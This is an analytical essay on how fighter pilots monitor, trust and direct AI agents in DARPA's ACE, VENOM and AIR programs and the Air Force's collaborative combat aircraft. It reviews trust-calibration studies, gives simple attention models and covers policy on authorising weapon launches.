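Danger is the hardest thing to reproduce. Highland said at a presentation to DARPA, according to Corridor Business Journal, that a pilot who turns on the combat autonomy "is actually putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". In the L-29, evaluation pilots relied on the safety pilot to keep them alive. They still faced physical risks that a simulator doesn't have, because they were in a fast jet near the ground or another aircraft's path. But a pilot who left the agent on may have reasonably expected the safety pilot in the front seat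 to deal with anything serious, and the indicators would record this as trust in the AI.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-analyses flight tests of a light two-seat aeroplane that software from Ribbit, a Canadian company, could operate from gate to gate. The autonomy was real. On flights with a safety pilot aboard, the software controlled the aircraft and the pilot could disengage it and fly by hand, so trusting it too much could have been dangerous. But the aircraft was slow and made ordinary flights, with no opponent and no battle to manage, and the team had originally collected the data to develop and demonstrate the software.

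ACE had three settings available, each with a limitation. In a simulator, a real agent can fly and make real mistakes, but nobody can get hurt. The staged L-29 flights added g-forces and some danger but put a human between the agent and the controls. The X-62A had a real agent in a real fighter, although it too carried a safety pilot. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell later tested whether a cockpit could correct where its pilot was looking. They again used the staged approach, with agents "simulated to be in control" of the jet.

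## Experiments on correcting pilots' attention and trust

Pilots need to check the agent often enough to catch its mistakes, but they gain almost nothing from having it if they watch it throughout a fight. Since 2022, researchers inside and outside ACE have tried to correct how much attention pilots give the agent, usually by changing what the cockpit shows and in one case by changing how the aircraft flies.

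### How often a pilot should look

A simple model shows why it is hard to balance monitoring the agent against other tasks. Suppose a glance at the agent takes g seconds, the pilot glances once every T seconds, and a dangerous mistake can be corrected for W seconds after it starts. Monitoring then takes g/T of the pilot's time, and the pilot catches W/T of the mistakes, or all of them if T is no longer than W. With one-second glances and a four-second window, a pilot who looks every four seconds catches every mistake but spends a quarter of the time monitoring. Looking every 20 seconds reduces monitoring to 5 percent of the pilot's time, but the pilot then catches only one mistake in five.

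Now let c be the value of a second of battle management, λ the number of dangerous mistakes per second, and L the cost of missing one. When T is at least W, the total cost per second is

cg/T + λL(1 − W/T) = λL + (cg − λLW)/T

If λLW is larger than cg, the expected loss keeps falling as the pilot looks more often, until T falls to W. If λLW is smaller, the pilot does best by never looking. Occasional glances are therefore never the best policy in this model. Looking is worthwhile when the chance of a dangerous mistake in any four seconds, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the value of one second spent on the wider battle.

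A missed failure can destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot, so an agent has to be extremely reliable before ignoring it makes sense. The window W can also be very short. In the head-on passes of 2023, the two jets could cover the distance between them in little more than a second, and with W at one second the pilot in this example would have to watch continuously. But the danger varies a great deal within a fight, so a pilot should watch closely in some phases and hardly at all in others. A pilot absorbed in another task may not know which phase the fight has reached, which is the argument for a system that tells the pilot when to look.

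Software that recognises danger can sometimes correct the agent directly, as the X-62A's automatic safety trips did. But detecting that two jets are low and close together is much easier than judging whether the agent's plan for that moment is sound, which a pilot may be able to do. I am more worried that pilots who get used to prompts may take the absence of one as proof that all is well, even when the prompting software has missed something.

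### Cues that raise or lower trust

SoarTech, the contractor for ACE's trust work, tried out cockpit cues in virtual reality. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes the company's designs for a pilot who is busy with other tasks while software flies a dogfight. To decide when trust needs correcting, Taylor borrows a rule from two other researchers, Okamura and Yamada. It compares the agent's real chance of success (A), the pilot's estimate of that chance (E), and the pilot's own chance when flying by hand (P):

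overtrust: E > P > A

undertrust: E < P < A

Suppose a pilot would succeed in 80 percent of fights by hand and believes the agent would succeed in 90 percent. If the agent would actually succeed in 70 percent, the pilot is wrong to leave it in control. If it would succeed in 85 percent, the pilot's overestimate doesn't count as an error under the rule, because the agent is still the better choice.

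The rule therefore helps decide who should fly, but not how closely the pilot should watch the agent. A pilot who thinks an 85-percent reliable agent is 99 percent reliable is right to leave it on, but will probably check it too rarely. The rule also does not account for what else the pilot could be doing. Handing a fight to an agent that flies slightly worse than the pilot may be sensible if it frees the pilot to direct several other aircraft.

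SoarTech displayed its cues over the usual flight information in the headset. One showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another showed separate software's estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A third warned of the direction and force of the next turn, with a voice alert for very hard turns.

Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The estimated chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it had to be reliable to be of any use. The turn warning did not fully work when pilots tried it. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, but the display had to change slowly enough for a person to follow.

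Calibration can mean telling a pilot to trust the software less, which Taylor calls counterintuitive. It is also commercially awkward, since a company would have to build a display that sometimes discourages the use of its customer's product.

### Prompting pilots in live flight

Smith and Schnell took the idea into the air, with partial funding from ACE, and published their results in January 2026. Participants did non-flying tasks related to the combat around them while their aircraft flew live combat manoeuvres, supposedly under an agent's control. They did this with and without what Smith and Schnell call an attention calibration system. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell. (The abstract gives the direction of these changes and not their size.)

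The result counts against the most obvious worry about prompts, that they would be one more distraction. If pilots did better at their task with less effort, the system probably saved more attention than it used. Of ACE's published work on trust, this experiment also comes closest to testing a remedy rather than a way to measure the problem.

But, as in the earlier L-29 experiment, there was no comparison with flying by hand, so the result cannot establish how much attention the agent itself freed. The three reported improvements also cover only half of the system's purpose. Smith and Schnell describe the problem as dividing attention between the task and monitoring the autonomy for safety. A crude device that told pilots to stop looking out of the window could also give them more time for the task, less to keep track of and fewer nervous glances, while leaving them less likely to catch a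 mistake. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how many of the agent's errors pilots noticed, and how quickly, with the system on and off.

Redirecting a pilot's gaze also makes trust harder to measure. The earlier ACE experiment on nine test pilots treated glances at the agent as a possible sign of distrust. A system that redirects gaze changes how often a pilot glances at the agent, whatever the pilot thinks of it. Any trust score that includes gaze could therefore rise just because the prompts worked.

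### Whether trust ought to rise

An attention system changes what the pilot notices but doesn't change the agent. If the agent was equally reliable with the system on and off, more trust is an improvement only for pilots who had trusted the agent too little.

The best argument for welcoming the rise in trust is that pilots rely on the warnings as well as the agent. A pilot who expects a timely warning can reasonably leave a fallible agent in control for longer, much as a driver can relax a little in a car with a good collision alarm. On this view, greater trust may be justified even though the agent has not improved, but only to the extent that the warnings come when they should, which again depends on how many errors the pilot catches.

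*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon technical information centre, attributes a deadly series of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot missile system to excess trust. Patriot formally kept a human in the loop, but its operators deferred to it so much that it became in effect fully autonomous, so a higher trust score would have been a warning sign.

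Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied the automation's accuracy, the usual way to test trust calibration. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator in missions against air defences. The system gave each of five possible targets a confidence score, and the experimenters made some scores accurate and others misleading. Participants could check the individual sensor readings behind a score, and a prompt reminded them to rate their trust if they had not done so for 45 seconds. Researchers can therefore compare trust with accuracy from one target to the next, which they could not do if the system had a single level of reliability.

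Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, used data from a similar experiment, in which people directed simulated drones looking for tornado survivors. The quality of the suggested flight paths switched between good and poor every three minutes, without announcement. Gibbs and colleagues understandably left out six participants whose trust ratings varied too little to train their model, but a calibration system has to find users who give good and bad advice the same rating.

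### The Trust Capstone and the planned X-62A flights

DARPA planned to follow the simulator-based Trust Capstone of January 2023 with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have published results from the capstone or any account of the flights, which may have taken place without publicity. The X-62A flew in 2023, but the public accounts of that campaign are about whether the agents fought safely. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the tests of April 2026, which covered infrared sensors, added safety rules and the installation of outside software.

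The gap matters because a trust-calibration flight could have combined the X-62A's real agent, which could make its own mistakes, with a pilot who had another task to do, as pilots did in the L-29 experiments.

Such flights would still have needed a good estimate of the agent's trustworthiness, and there was little data for one. Javorsek (2022) compared the Air Force's data with that of self-driving car companies in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing he gave after leaving DARPA to lead operational testing of the F-35. The companies had spent 20 years driving thousands of vehicles for hundreds of millions of miles, while the Air Force had one X-62A and very few flight hours. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car needs to drive 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. He proposed turning whole squadrons of crewed fighters into test aircraft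 for autonomy, with pilots supervising the software as they flew. This would produce far more data, though at first it would also give those pilots another thing to watch.

### Who decides when control changes hands

The US Army has studied whether software should take over a task by itself or wait for the pilot's consent, a question ACE's published experiments leave mostly open. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They used a desktop simulator to do four jobs at once: putting out warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of jobs in progress. When the estimate was too high, the software moved to take over a job, and when it was too low, the software moved to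 hand one back.

Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two, handovers were voluntary: a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other two, handovers were forced, and the software made them itself. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the workload estimate, the handover thresholds and some settings the aviator could adjust. The automation's skill stayed the same throughout, at a target score of about 80 percent, or 85 for the drifting circle.

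| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
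| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

When the aviators controlled the handovers, they understood the situation better and their radio scores averaged about 69, compared with 44 when the software decided. One of the questions testing their understanding asked which jobs had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember a change they made themselves. This may account for part of the gain in understanding, but not for the higher radio scores.

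The X-62A's safety trips are forced handovers. The test pilots who took control of the jet were already watching the fight, but a battle manager would have to take control in the middle of another task. In an emergency, there may be no time for a gentler handover, and Vogl and colleagues accept forced ones in such cases.

Their conclusion about trust is less secure. They treat looking less at an automated job as a sign of more trust, and on that basis report that voluntary handovers improved trust (p = 0.002 for the trust measures together). After correction for the number of tests, only the fuel job showed a clear difference on its own, with aviators looking at it about half as much when handovers were voluntary. The aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed. In the L-29 experiments, Highland and colleagues had used pilots' ratings to validate gaze and other indicators, which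 is a problem if gaze and ratings can diverge this much.

Vogl and colleagues also describe the lower level of monitoring as better calibrated. The experiment cannot show this, for the same reason that Smith and Schnell's rise in trust is ambiguous. Because the automation scored only 80 percent, the aviators who kept checking the fuel may have been the better calibrated ones.

Vogl and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusions about the panel. Multitasking and anticipation were both better with the panel, and the workload ratings were about the same. Yet the researchers conclude that it increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened the ability to anticipate, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding operations. Either the averages or the interpretation must contain an error, perhaps from reversing the scores so that higher numbers meant more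 workload. Until this is resolved, the study is poor evidence against SoarTech's cues or for any conflict with Smith and Schnell, who found that adding a system to the cockpit reduced workload.

### Adjusting the aircraft to the operator's gaze

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology adapted the aircraft's behaviour to the operator's gaze instead of trying to redirect the gaze. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) put 21 people, five of them licensed pilots, in a simulated surveillance aircraft. An automated pilot flew while the participant chose where to go, identified 15 or 20 ships and reported the hostile ones. Flying within range of a hostile ship's weapons damaged the aircraft.

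The safety limit works on a margin h, which is positive outside a ship's weapon range and zero at its edge. The software lets the margin shrink only as fast as this condition allows:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin h therefore can never fall below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value. The closer the aircraft gets to the danger zone, the more slowly it must approach, and in theory it never crosses the edge. If time is in seconds and α is 0.1, the aircraft can lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin each second, so halving the margin takes at least about seven seconds. A larger α permits a faster approach.

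The fixed version of the limit kept α at 0.1. The adaptive version raised α to as much as 100 times that value while the participant looked at the operator's screen, and lowered it again while the participant looked elsewhere. Missions took an average of 229 seconds with no limit, 367 with the fixed limit and 241 with the adaptive one. Both limits prevented almost all damage, except when someone changed course at full speed at the edge of a danger zone and the software could not find a safe command. Participants reported the most workload with no limit and the least with the fixed one.

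This supports the ACE researchers' belief that a cockpit can use a pilot's gaze in real time, and the time saved is large. However, the experiment did not measure trust, and the rule would not transfer directly to a dogfight. The Georgia Tech operator's screen showed a map with the aircraft, the ships and the danger zones, so an operator looking at the screen was also watching the automated pilot. In ACE's experiments, the pilot had to look up from the mission manager task to see the fight. If a fighter loosened the agent's limits whenever its pilot looked at the task, it would give the agent the most freedom when nobody was watching. Reversing the rule would be safer, but then the agent would have to fight cautiously whenever the pilot was doing the job that DARPA wanted to free them for.

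*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, found a conflict between relief and awareness. When the automated pilot only flew from point to point, 70.3 percent of participants passed a question about their awareness of the situation, compared with 44.4 percent when it avoided threats by itself. Automated threat avoidance reduced damage to the aircraft but left more participants unprepared to take over.

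### Predicting trust from the body

To correct a pilot's trust during a fight, a system must first estimate it without asking the pilot. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing this than the earlier questionnaires. Twelve people, mostly young and with science or engineering backgrounds, checked a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Each worked with four versions of the system on different days. The versions were right either 84 or 67 percent of the time, and some gave explanations in natural language while others were terse.

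The task stopped every 45 seconds for a rating of trust on a sliding scale, which produced 2,304 ratings. Meanwhile sensors recorded heartbeat, breathing, sweat, eye movements and two kinds of brain activity. Rindfuss and colleagues combined these with people's actions in the task and their answers to personality surveys. They fitted a model to five of the six trials in each session and used it to predict the sixth. To score the predictions they used

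Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average rating)

The model scored 0.64 on average, on a measure where always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Like the ACE work, this suggests that bodily signals and behaviour carry usable information about trust during a task. It does not show that a cockpit system could estimate a new pilot's trust. Some participants gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones, and the model had been trained on data from all of them, collected on the same day and with the same version of the system. Much of its score may come from having learned each person's usual level. Because the researchers chose the test trial at random, the model could also learn from trials that came after the one it predicted. It did worst with people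 whose trust swung sharply, for whom a timely correction would matter most.

Rindfuss and colleagues also warn that they cannot separate trust from workload when they measure how people divide their attention. ACE's gaze and workload indicators have the same ambiguity. They propose testing the model next on people whose data were not used to train it. If it fails, every pilot might need to provide their own training data, which in this experiment took four laboratory visits and 192 interruptions per person.

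## Successor aircraft and the move to commanding teams

In ACE's trust experiments, a touchscreen task stood in for battle management. Since October 2025, fighter pilots have given orders in flight to real uncrewed jets, and since July 2026 an agent has flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. DARPA's plan called for both at once, with a pilot directing other aircraft while software flew the pilot's own, but so far the two capabilities have developed separately.

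### Monitoring, directing and managing from outside the fight

Officials and journalists use phrases such as "battle manager", "quarterback" and "human on the loop" for three different jobs. The first is monitoring, where a pilot watches the agent flying their own jet and takes over if it goes wrong. The second is directing, where a pilot in a fighter tells other aircraft what to do. The third is managing a battle from a ground station or a command aircraft, away from the fighting.

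| Job | Where the person sits | Who flies that aircraft | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Fighter | Agent | F-16s in the VENOM program |
| Directing | Fighter | The pilot | F-22 pilot commanding one YFQ-44A |
| Managing from outside | Ground station or command aircraft | Nobody, or another pilot | Ground operator commanding a YFQ-42A |
| DARPA's battle manager | Fighter | Agent | None in public tests so far |

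A pilot monitoring an aircraft may have a second or two to prevent a crash. A pilot directing other aircraft usually has longer, but has to keep track of them when they may be far out of sight. A ground station operator feels no g-forces and can hand part of the work to a colleague, but depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. Success in one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of success in the others.

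ACE mostly tested monitoring, which was all the safety pilots in the X-62A did during the dogfights. The pilots in the L-29 experiments monitored the agent and did a mission manager task that imitated the mental work of directing. A later L-29 exercise came closer to managing from a command aircraft, with the battle manager riding in a third jet while AI controlled two others.

### VENOM: ordinary F-16s with a switch

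The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) is a joint program of DARPA and the Air Force that began under ACE. ("Viper" is the pilots' nickname for the F-16.) ACE contractors designed a kit that connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying one of the converted jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026), pilots began flying the modified aircraft in June to check that the new equipment worked, and the agent took control about a month later.

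James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the ACE dogfights and was by then the DARPA program manager, said the VENOM kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. The X-62A is a unique aircraft that engineers have been rebuilding since the 1990s. If the kit works with standard F-16 software, the Air Force could in principle fit it to many more jets without designing each conversion from scratch.

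With only the X-62A, DARPA could not fly two AI-piloted F-16s as a team. It now plans to test multiple agents together in live flight, which requires several aircraft. More aircraft also produce more data. A single jet flying three times a week would take 19 years to make the roughly 3,000 accident-free flights needed to show an accident rate of no more than one in 1,000, whereas five jets would take a little under four. Both figures assume the software stays the same throughout, which it did not in ACE and probably won't in VENOM.

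According to Stassis, the pilots in the VENOM cockpits monitor the agents to make sure that each flight meets its test objectives. The switch gives them a simple way to intervene, but it only protects a pilot who notices the problem in time. It would be less useful to someone absorbed in a battle many miles away.

### Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR covers combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, and DARPA intends it to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed jets. In ACE, DARPA used dogfighting as the first task for AI agents, and in AIR it will find out how much of what they learned carries over to this kind of combat.

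Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine and long-range combat as the next step. Valpiani was more cautious about that step, saying in DARPA's announcement that it was still unclear how well AI agents would perform, or how far people could rely on them, amid the "extreme fog and friction" of a real war.

Uncertain sensor data is part of the difficulty. The agents in the 2020 tournament and the 2023 flights received the opponent's exact position. At long range, an agent has to estimate it from radar and other sensors, and small errors in angle become large errors in position. A one-degree error misplaces an aircraft 1,000 feet away by about 17 feet, but one 40 nautical miles away by about 0.7 nautical miles. Sensors may also give conflicting readings, or one may lose the target for half a minute, during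 which the target can turn.

An opponent can also make the data worse by jamming a radar or sending decoys. Suppose two real fighters and eight decoys appear, and the software classifies any contact correctly 90 percent of the time. On average it will label 1.8 fighters and 0.8 decoys as real, so about 69 percent of the contacts it marks for attack are real fighters. If the enemy sends 18 decoys instead of eight, that figure falls to 50 percent, even though the software is as accurate as before. An agent trained against few decoys might not allow for this, and neither might a pilot who learned to trust it under those conditions.

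Long delays between a decision and its result make it harder for a reinforcement learning agent to learn. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by γⁿ, where n is the number of decisions in between and γ is a little below 1. If an agent makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, the reward for a burst of gunfire that takes effect one second after the decision that made it possible keeps 90 percent of its value (0.99¹⁰). If a missile takes a minute to reach its target, 600 decisions separate the launch from the result, so the reward keeps about 0.2 percent of its value (0.99⁶⁰⁰) and gives the agent almost no signal that the launch was a good decision.

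Raising γ to 0.9999 restores 94 percent of the value, but the agent then gives nearly equal credit to all 600 decisions, most of which had nothing to do with the hit. Another solution is to have one part of the software choose tactics and another handle the controls. If the first part chooses a tactic every ten seconds, it makes only six decisions between launch and result. Lockheed's tournament agent had this kind of layered design, but its selector still chose ten times a second.

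Adding aircraft multiplies the number of possible decisions. Four fighters that can each attack any of four opponents have 4⁴, or 256, ways to assign targets. If the opponents add four decoys, there are 8⁴, or 4,096. It also becomes harder to assign credit for a win, because an aircraft that never fired may have decided the fight by drawing the enemy in the wrong direction.

Beyond-visual-range combat is harder for the agent than a dogfight, but it may suit the pilot as battle manager better. A dogfight leaves a human almost no time to intervene, which was why Frank Kendall argued that a person in the loop would lose. If the aircraft start dozens of miles apart and missiles take tens of seconds to arrive, a pilot may have time to compare options, change the plan or call off an attack.

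DARPA names Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland as AIR's new manager, succeeding Valpiani. He is almost certainly the Patrick Highland who led the 2022 study of pilots' trust in the L-29, since both are Air Force officers with doctorates who work on autonomy in air combat, although the announcement does not mention the study. If so, he should know the human side of the problem well. Highland spoke of creating "dominant autonomy" for long-range fights between several aircraft, but did not say whether AIR would measure pilots' trust or attention as ACE had.

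### The X-62A finds its own targets

Tests on the X-62A have meanwhile begun to address the perfect-information problem. In April 2026, in a test series named HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School let agents steer the aircraft towards others using live data from a podded infrared sensor. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin supplied both the sensor and the agents.

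An infrared sensor detects another aircraft's heat without emitting a signal that would reveal its own position. It measures direction well but gives only indirect evidence of distance, such as how the direction changes as the jet manoeuvres. An agent using one therefore has to act on incomplete information and sometimes manoeuvre to improve it, which none of the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials had to do.

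Twenty-seven intercepts in a month is a respectable number for one experimental aircraft, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many the agents attempted. An intercept is also easier than a fight, because the agent only has to reach the other aircraft. It is easier still if the target flies steadily across an empty sky, whereas an enemy would try to break the sensor's lock, hide among other aircraft or shoot first.

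The Test Pilot School ran a second series in the same month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in which the X-62A used an agent from a company other than its main contractors. Engineers finished ground testing for both series within three months. According to Kohler, the jet's next upgrade stage will add a radar, more computing power and modern network links. The radar would let agents measure distance directly, which infrared does not. The network links matter more for commanding teams, because aircraft that cannot share what they detect are hard to direct as a group.

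### Fighter pilots take command of uncrewed jets

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly under the direction of fighter crews. The two designs now flying are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Dark Merlin. Before either was ready to be commanded from a fighter, companies practised with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone.

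General Atomics dates the first of these flights to 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). An F-22 pilot over the Nevada test range used a tablet to command one MQ-20. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that General Atomics paid for the flight. Alert 5's *GA-ASI's MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* describes the flight mainly as a test of whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably.

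In a second test, reported in February 2026, the pilot gave more varied orders. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the pilot told the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints (positions on its route), fly combat air patrols (holding an area and watching for enemy aircraft) and carry out simulated attacks on threats. The orders went through Bashi, an interface made by the software company Autonodyne. In June, *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reported a similar demonstration with an F-35, over a data link that reached beyond the line of sight.

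These orders differ greatly in how much they leave to the drone. Moving a waypoint is close to remote control, because the pilot has already decided where the aircraft should go. An order to patrol an area leaves the route and timing to the software. An order to attack a threat may let the software decide everything except the target. A pilot who has to supply fewer details has more attention for the rest of the battle, but must trust the agent's judgement more.

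That summer, F-35s and F-15Es flew alongside the new CCAs but did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot became the first fighter pilot to control one. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software carried out the orders, flew what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. The Air Force plans to pair CCAs with the F-22 first and is considering several other fighters.

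An F-22 pilot directing a drone is the clearest sign so far that part of the battle manager's job is moving into real cockpits. But the F-22 has no ACE agent to fly it, so the pilot had to direct the drone on top of the usual work. The CCA flights leave out the automation DARPA wanted in the pilot's own jet and rely on the uncrewed jet needing very little attention.

On 10 November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several CCAs in formation for the first time and used them to carry out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. If aircraft can coordinate among themselves, a pilot might give one order to the group instead of one to each aircraft, which would greatly reduce the pilot's workload. Formation flying does not by itself show that a pilot can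 direct the group well, especially once the aircraft have to split up.

Ground operators have also done much of the commanding. Military Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes a flight in which a YFQ-42A followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. The flight is good evidence about the software and the data link, but it provides little evidence about a pilot doing the same thing from a fighter, because the operator wasn't flying an aircraft or under fire.

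### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

The pilot commanded one uncrewed aircraft in each F-22 flight described above. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the pilots' workload. The Air Force's chief of staff said that October's flight showed "the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming". That claim is hard to assess without knowing how well the pilot handled their other tasks.

Scielzo and Lin cite a definition by the Air Force's scientific advisers in which CCAs reduce the pilot's workload because they can carry out high-level orders by themselves. Directing a CCA is surely less work than flying it by remote control, but it is more work than having no CCA, unless the CCA takes over a task the pilot would otherwise have to do, such as searching for a radar site.

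A simple calculation shows why a test with one aircraft says little about several. Suppose each uncrewed aircraft needs a new order every T seconds, an order takes s seconds to work out and enter, and the pilot can spare a fraction f of the time. The largest number of aircraft the pilot can keep supplied with orders is

N = fT / s

rounded down. Let an order take six seconds. The figures below are invented, with a pilot who has half the time free when flying by hand. With an agent flying the jet, the pilot is assumed to spend a quarter of the time checking it and have the rest free.

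| | Quiet period (an order every 60 s) | Busy period (an order every 15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies by hand, f = 0.5 | 5 aircraft | 1 aircraft |
| Agent flies, pilot monitors it, f = 0.75 | 7 aircraft | 1 aircraft |

With these numbers, the agent in the pilot's own jet helps in the quiet period but makes no difference in the busy one. Making the uncrewed aircraft more independent helps more. If they needed an order only every 30 seconds in the busy period, the pilot could direct two while flying by hand and three with an agent flying. The formula overestimates how many aircraft a pilot can direct, because it treats orders as evenly spaced, while in a battle several aircraft are likely to need one at the same moment.

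In the simulator experiment by Scielzo and Lin, each participant directed four CCAs by tablet, the largest number in these studies, in missions of up to 15 minutes. Participants had to tell real air-defence radars from decoys, and in half the missions they also had to avoid fishing boats that turned hostile. After each mission, they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

The extra task clearly raised workload ratings in only one of the two missions that included it. In one mission, people who reported more workload identified targets less accurately (a correlation of −0.45), but there was no such relationship in the other missions. Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding the boats was too easy. Every participant had four aircraft throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether four are harder to direct than two, or how many would be too many.

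Its results on trust are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust at an average of 3.8 in missions with mostly accurate advice and 2.4 in missions with mostly misleading advice. They also followed the accurate advice more often. Both results are consistent with calibrated trust. But after each decision, participants received a message saying whether they had identified the target correctly. A pilot fighting at long range may wait minutes for that information or never get it. Without the messages, participants' trust might have matched the advice's accuracy much less closely.

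Scielzo and Lin also found that early impressions lasted, and trust changed little when the advice went from good to bad, or from bad to good, within a mission. This would be dangerous if an enemy held back its decoys until later in a battle. However, the paper describes one of the missions inconsistently. The first three recommendations are good according to the text, but the design table marks all five as bad. The finding needs to be repeated before anyone uses it to design a cockpit.

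The study has other limits. Half of the participants were not pilots, and the pilots had an average age of 50. The training company CAE funded the work and employs both researchers. Even so, the study comes closer to testing how people direct a team than anything ACE published, because participants gave orders to several aircraft and had to deal with the consequences.

### Who authorises a missile launch

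In July 2026 the Air Force fired a missile from a CCA for the first time. A YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a virtual target. The missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, before the test the drone first carried inert missiles to show that it still handled properly, and engineers then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's weapon commands precisely.

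Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports that a human operator authorised the launch. That operator was probably not in a fighter, since no fighter pilot took control of a CCA in flight until October. The F-22 pilot who did so directed only simulated combat tasks, so no pilot has yet been shown approving a real launch from a CCA while flying a fighter.

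The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser than this practice. First issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say that a person must approve every shot. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from its main safeguard, a review by senior officials. The Department of Defense explains that this review takes place before the department develops a weapon and again before it deploys it.

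The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories.

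Whether a CCA acts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon can depend on how the pilot words an order. If the pilot marks one hostile fighter and tells the CCA to attack it, the CCA is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot tells it to shoot down anything hostile that enters an area, and the software decides what is hostile, the CCA is acting as an autonomous weapon. Broad orders save the pilot the most attention. A rule that required approval for every shot would therefore limit how many aircraft one pilot could direct in a busy fight, while a looser rule would raise that number by taking the pilot out of individual decisions.

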